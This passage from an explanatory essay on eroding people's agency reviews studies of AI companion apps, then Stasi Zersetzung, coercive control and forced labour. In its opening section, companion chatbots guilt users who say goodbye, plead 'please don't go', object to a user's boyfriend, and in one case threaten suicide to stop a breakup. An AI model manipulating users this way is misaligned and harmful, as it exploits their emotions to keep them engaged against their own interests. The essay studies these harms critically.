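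Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did any of this. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. That is plausible, but one exception is weak evidence because Flourish may differ from the others in many ways.

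De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a test companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a polite farewell, and 3.6 if the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing. They stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in anger, but apparently not because they enjoyed it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving.

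Even the most effective tactic kept people for only about a minute and a half on average, so the effect on any one evening is small. The researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to go on talking. In De Freitas and colleagues' data from three chatbots, including Flourish, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, so companions often have no goodbye to respond to.

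Leaving an app for good can be harder. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps in November 2025, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription. They recorded 276 dark patterns, and in four of the apps it was unclear how to unsubscribe. When the researchers told the companions they were about to cancel and delete the app, Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked why they wanted to end the chats. These were single replies, so they show what a new user may encounter but not how often.

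Rauh and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern if it benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This lets them audit an app without guessing at anyone's motives, but the number of dark patterns they find can't show whether a company meant to trap its customers.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another woman's companion objected to her human boyfriend and sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. The participants volunteered, and some had already written publicly about their experiences, so they may not be typical.

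The most extreme case was an AI companion that insulted a 21-year-old woman, told her to change her dress before a party, and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Chen and Hiniker describe behaviour like this as design that serves the product at the user's expense. But another user had created this companion, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The threat may have come from that description, from love stories in the model's training data, or from a company's efforts to keep people talking, and the chat log would look the same in each case. The woman ended the relationship, but said the threat had left her afraid to try another.

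## Documented cases and surveys of people under sustained attack

In an experiment, a person usually faces one mild attack for about an hour. Some people have faced several severe attacks at once for years. The evidence about them comes from secret police files, court cases and surveys, and the best-documented victims include East German dissidents, people with controlling partners, and forced labourers.

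### Zersetzung in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, at first arrested most of the people it considered enemies. By the mid-1970s the government wanted international recognition and had signed an agreement to respect human rights, so the Stasi needed a less visible method. Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, set out the rules for what it called Zersetzung, or decomposition. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, officers used it mainly when an arrest would have been politically awkward. *Vertiefung Methoden der Stasi*, a teaching text from the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, traces the methods back to the 1950s.

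The directive was meant to leave opponents "splintered, paralysed, disorganised and isolated" and to make them stop their activities or never begin them. One of its methods was to organise failures in a person's work and social life to undermine their self-confidence. Another was to damage their reputation by mixing true information with plausible falsehoods that nobody could disprove.

An organised failure can combine three of Swarup's attacks. Suppose the Stasi gets a publisher to reject a writer's book, which blocks his plan (A1). He doesn't know the real reason, so he may decide he has no talent and give up writing (A4). If a rumour has also turned his friends against him, he has lost the people who might have told him otherwise and finds it harder to learn the truth about anything (A5). He is then in much the same position as Tom, the job applicant with an unknown opponent.

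*Zersetzung als moderne Repressionsmaßnahme* (Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, 2023) describes the case of Herr P., who was under sustained attack for over ten years. He had criticised the publishing house where he worked, left the official trade union and applied to leave the country. People at work belittled and slandered him. He lost part of his pay and eventually the right to work at all. The Stasi also discredited him in front of his son, which caused bitter rifts in the family, and the son later took his own life. Herr P. learned many of the details only when he read his file.

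LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an account from Brandenburg's commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, reports that victims could recognise trouble at work as repression fairly easily, but that a campaign to break up a marriage was much harder to recognise because it looked like private misfortune. In one case, agents repeatedly made small changes to a woman's tidy flat, and she suffered terribly because she could find no rational explanation. This resembles gaslighting, except that nobody told her she had imagined the changes.

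The dissident Siegfried Reiprich lost his friends' trust after the Stasi arrested several people in his circle in November 1976 and deliberately left him free. Interrogators told the prisoners, or hinted to them, that he had given evidence against them. Their suspicion was reasonable, because they could see that he hadn't been locked up. Some of them repeated the accusation publicly after East Germany had expelled them to the West, and the rumour disappeared completely only when the Stasi's files were opened.

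Seeking help could make an attack worse. In 1983 the Stasi circulated faked pictures suggesting that a pastor in a Berlin peace group was having an affair. After four weeks she went to the police. The Stasi then had the police question her friends, relatives and strangers, which spread the rumour, and the police wouldn't let her withdraw her complaint. The Stasi also sent many of its staff to the group's public meetings, mainly to make the discussions unattractive to anyone looking for open debate, much as flooding a useful forum can drive people away.

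### Effects on the victims and limits of the files

In 2007, Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that Zersetzung had done lasting harm to about 5,000 people, according to LAkD. *The long arm of repression* reports that 15% of the former East Germans it surveyed said repression had affected them personally, which is a much larger figure but answers a much broader question.

In studies cited by Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, 60% to 70% of the Zersetzung victims examined had a mental disorder, most often a mood disorder such as depression. Victims also felt less able than the general population to cope with challenges in their lives, which is the closest these studies come to measuring agency. However, people who were badly affected may have been more likely to take part.

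Who takes part in a study can also hide harm. *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression* (Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 people who reported such repression with 51 other former East Germans. An earlier study of the same people had found more anxiety, depression and trauma symptoms among the victims. In the 2026 study, participants gave a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of two assessors who showed no reaction. The victims reported more stress overall, but their stress hormone levels and heart rates did not differ significantly from those of the other group.

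But 20 of the 49 victims did not take the stress test, compared with 4 of the other 51. These 20 had experienced about as much repression as the victims who took it, but were more anxious and depressed. The researchers had already turned away 12 potential participants from the victim group for psychological instability, and only one from the other group. The test may therefore show only that the victims who had coped best reacted normally. Even some who took it said the bare basement room reminded them of Stasi interrogations, and the researchers moved the test to a larger, brighter room.

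The Stasi's files are good evidence of what its officers intended, but officers wrote them for their superiors and had reason to exaggerate their successes. *Aktenlage*, Henke and Engelmann's collection about the files, has a chapter on how a writer's interests shaped their contents. A file may also contain plans that nobody carried out, and it can't show whether a marriage would have failed without the Stasi's interference. A victim who discovers that the Stasi caused one failure may start to blame it for others that had ordinary causes.

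It is also unclear how well Zersetzung served the state. Herr P. lost his livelihood, but his treatment may not have discouraged anyone else. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand say that research on repression has found no clear relationship between how much repression a government uses and how much protest it faces.

### Coercive control and lost liberty

When the attacker is an intimate partner, the victim normally knows who is responsible, but outsiders may not see how serious the abuse is. The sociologist Evan Stark blamed this partly on courts that deal with each assault separately. Many assaults look minor on their own, so offenders receive light penalties or none. In the Power and Control interview *Evan Stark*, he estimates that in 60% of cases the violence is part of a broader pattern of intimidation, isolation and control. He thinks the law should treat this pattern as a more fundamental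 crime.

Stark called this pattern coercive control and argued that its main harm is the loss of liberty, not physical injury. A woman who has to account for every pound she spends and ask permission to see her sister can hardly plan a day for herself, even if she is never injured.

The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* draws on Stark's work to recommend that domestic violence laws refer to coercive and controlling behaviour and drop the term "psychological violence", because laws containing that term have led to the arrest of victims. A single insult during a quarrel could count as psychological violence, even if the victim said it, whereas control requires a pattern of behaviour.

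The Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics's *Domestic abuse prevalence and trends, England and Wales* (2025) defines controlling behaviour as acts designed to make a person subordinate or dependent by cutting them off from support, exploiting their resources, taking away what they need to resist or escape, and regulating their daily life. It defines coercive behaviour as the use of assault, threats or humiliation to harm, punish or frighten the victim. Most of this behaviour is plan blocking and option restriction (A6). The definition doesn't require the controller to change what the victim wants.

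### Official figures and the dispute over them

About 4.7 million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, or 9.6%, experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026, according to ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026). The previous year's figure was 3.8 million. ONS thinks part of the increase is real, but changes to the survey may have exaggerated it. The figures include people who experienced a single incident, so they don't show how many lived under someone's control.

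The police recorded 49,557 offences of coercive control in the year to March 2025, about 6% of all recorded domestic abuse crimes. The number has risen in recent years, but ONS says this may be because the police have become better at recognising the offence. The survey can't provide a separate estimate of coercive control because its questions don't fully match the legal definition.

Court records of convictions may also leave out some of the worst cases. ONS reports that 16,416 domestic abuse prosecutions ended without a conviction in the year to March 2026, 7,599 of them for reasons connected with the victim, such as withdrawing the accusation or not coming to court. Some of these victims may still have been under the defendant's control.

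Abuse through phones and accounts is even harder to count. A partner who can read someone's messages may learn that she is viewing a flat on Saturday and find a way to stop her. ONS's overview gives no separate figure for such abuse. The police category of malicious communications, which covers threatening messages, made up at most 11% of the 188,462 stalking and harassment offences linked to domestic abuse in the year to March 2025. But since 2023 the police have not had to record these messages separately when a victim reports another crime by the same person at the same time. The category may also leave out people who secretly read a partner's e-mail, since they may not send threatening messages.

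The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Domestic abuse estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2025) explains that the survey's designers had to avoid missing victims, who may not recognise control as abuse while they are still in the relationship, without counting other people who may report experiences that weren't abusive. After an earlier set of questions on coercive control was tested between 2017 and 2019, the Office for National Statistics was unsure whether it captured what victims went through.

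In the year to March 2025, 1.7% of people reported abuse by a current partner and 5.0% by an ex-partner. The difference could arise because people recognise abuse only after they leave, because abuse leads to separation, or because it continues after separation. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it classifies partners by whether the couple were still together at the time of the interview.

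The charity Women's Aid objected when the Office for National Statistics published figures on how many people had experienced abusive behaviour without saying how it had affected them. It argued that this misrepresented domestic abuse, understated the difference between women and men, and missed coercive control. The figures would count someone whose partner once insulted her the same as someone too frightened to leave the house.

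The ONS has since tried grouping victims by how many kinds of abuse they have experienced since age 16 and how many effects it had on them. It found that 17.2% of people had low numbers of both, 6.7% had medium numbers and 1.8% had high numbers. Women were significantly more likely than men to be in the medium and high groups, which supports the charity's point about sex differences.

The new measure still has a serious gap because, except for physical abuse, it doesn't count how often each kind of behaviour happened. A man who checked his wife's phone every day for ten years adds no more to her total than one who checked it once. To measure the loss Stark describes, a survey would have to ask what people could do without permission, such as spend money or visit a friend.

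Victims can describe this loss directly, but they usually do so afterwards. *How to tell a new story about battering* (2011) discusses a film by advocates for abused women and suggests that a first-person story can present the victim as both trapped and perceptive, which is fairer than treating her as helpless. But a woman who can now explain how her husband controlled her may not have understood it at the time, and a jury could wrongly take her insight as evidence that she was free to leave.

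### Eleven signs of forced labour

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, defines forced labour as work that a person has not offered to do voluntarily and that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty". It lists eleven indicators of possible cases. Intertek's *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update* notes that a 2025 revision kept all eleven but explained them in more practical terms, for example by mentioning migrant status under the indicator "abuse of vulnerability".

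The ILO doesn't use Swarup's categories. The table lists each indicator under the attack it resembles most, though several could go under more than one.

| Indicator | Closest attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | Option restriction (A6) | The employer exploits the worker's lack of alternatives |
| Deception | Corruption of belief formation (A5) | The worker chooses the job on false information |
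| Restriction of movement | Plan blocking (A1) | Attempts to leave fail |
| Isolation | Corruption of belief formation (A5) | Nobody can correct what the employer says |
| Physical and sexual violence | Option restriction (A6) | Refusing becomes dangerous |
| Intimidation and threats | Option restriction (A6) | Leaving carries a penalty |
| Retention of identity documents | Plan blocking (A1) | Most plans to leave need the documents |
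| Withholding of wages | Option restriction (A6) | Leaving means losing money already earned |
| Debt bondage | Option restriction (A6) | The debt makes other jobs unaffordable or risky |
| Abusive working and living conditions | Planning disruption (A2) | Hunger and discomfort take up the worker's attention |
| Excessive overtime | Planning disruption (A2) | The worker has no time or energy to plan |

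Desire shaping (A3) and discouragement don't appear in the table. An employer who has taken a worker's passport doesn't need her to want the job. The ILO also chose signs that can alert an outsider, and a passport in the employer's safe is easier to find than a worker's belief that escape is hopeless, which threats may well produce. The conditions in the last two rows could leave a worker like Raz's hounded woman, able to think only about getting through the day.

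The latest global estimate is that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. It comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, which the human rights group Walk Free produced with the ILO and the International Organization for Migration, and draws on surveys in 68 countries. Household surveys tend to miss people in forced commercial sexual exploitation, so the researchers also used records of trafficking victims whom organisations had already identified. Those victims may not be typical of the ones nobody has found.

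The figure equals about 3.5 people in every 1,000, a rate low enough for small survey errors to matter. *The ILO's governance of forced labour* observes that numbers like this attract policymakers' attention because they simplify a complicated phenomenon. The total combines people held by debts, threats and violence, so it is a poor measure of how much agency each of them has lost.

### How the attacks combine

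Plan blocking and option restriction occur in all three settings, but adversaries with different aims add different attacks. The Stasi mainly wanted dissidents to stop what they were doing, and discouraging them achieved this as well as changing their views would have. Its directive did mention changing opponents' views, but Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand say that stopping opposition came first. An employer who uses forced labour needs the victim to keep working, so making her give up on everything would be counterproductive. A controlling partner may want obedience in every part of life, which requires regulating many small plans, whereas an employer might block only a few large ones.

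The sources only partly establish the order of events. The Stasi watched people closely before choosing measures to suit them. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand retell a case of online persecution that followed a similar course. State agents in Nicaragua spied on the online activity of a nurse who had treated members of the opposition, then flooded her accounts with accusations and spread intimate pictures. Government supporters then harassed her, and she lost her job. She became depressed and seldom went out, received death threats even after moving to another city, and finally saw exile as her only way out.

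The attacks follow no single sequence across all three settings. In forced labour, deception about a job has to come before the worker accepts it, and an employer can withhold wages only after she has earned some. The British definition of controlling behaviour lists isolation first, but the list does not give the order in which the acts happen.

Isolation appears in the Stasi directive, the British definition and the ILO's list, but not among Swarup's six attacks. It mostly makes the other attacks more effective. If Mara's manager drives away her friends, she has nobody to tell her that his pass rates are false, drive her to the exam or lend her the course fee. Losing her friends is also a harm in itself, because seeing them is one of the things she wants to do and she no longer has that option.

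The case of Wolfgang Templin, an East German dissident, suggests how much other people's help can matter. The Stasi answered classified advertisements in his name, and for weeks angry strangers arrived expecting to buy or sell things. Templin collected the cards sent in his name and showed them to later visitors, who calmed down once they realised something was wrong. He then made the story public, and the Stasi stopped after the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it, as LAkD recounts. Reiprich had no comparable evidence to show his friends. But two cases can't establish that isolation explains the difference, since the trick played on Templin was also cruder.

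### What helped people recover

Publicity ended the campaign against Templin, and the opening of the files cleared Reiprich's name. Both gave people evidence that didn't depend on the victim's word. But exposure couldn't restore everything, and Herr P. learned from his file what had happened to his family only after the damage was done.

Understanding an attack while it is happening may help protect people. Marheinecke and colleagues suggest that committed dissidents may have expected repression and seen it as part of their resistance, while people who didn't know why they were targets may have blamed themselves. This could help explain why some victims recovered and others with similar experiences did not, but the researchers have not yet tested it. The evidence on social support is mixed. In their earlier study, victims showed more signs of cellular ageing only if they had little support,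 but in the stress test, support made no measurable difference.

In *The long arm of repression*, victims who had received psychotherapy trusted institutions more than victims who had not. Therapy may have restored some of their trust, or people with more trust may have been more willing to seek therapy. Other victims may have good reason to hesitate to seek it. Marheinecke and colleagues cite a study in which German healthcare professionals had more negative attitudes towards people with a history of political repression than towards other former East Germans.

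Leaving doesn't help victims of coercive control much if the controller can follow them. The Advocates for Human Rights describe Stark's approach as a shift away from getting victims to leave and towards denying offenders access to them. Similarly, a forced labourer can travel again as soon as she gets her passport back, but if she still owes her recruiter money, he may be able to pressure her wherever she goes.
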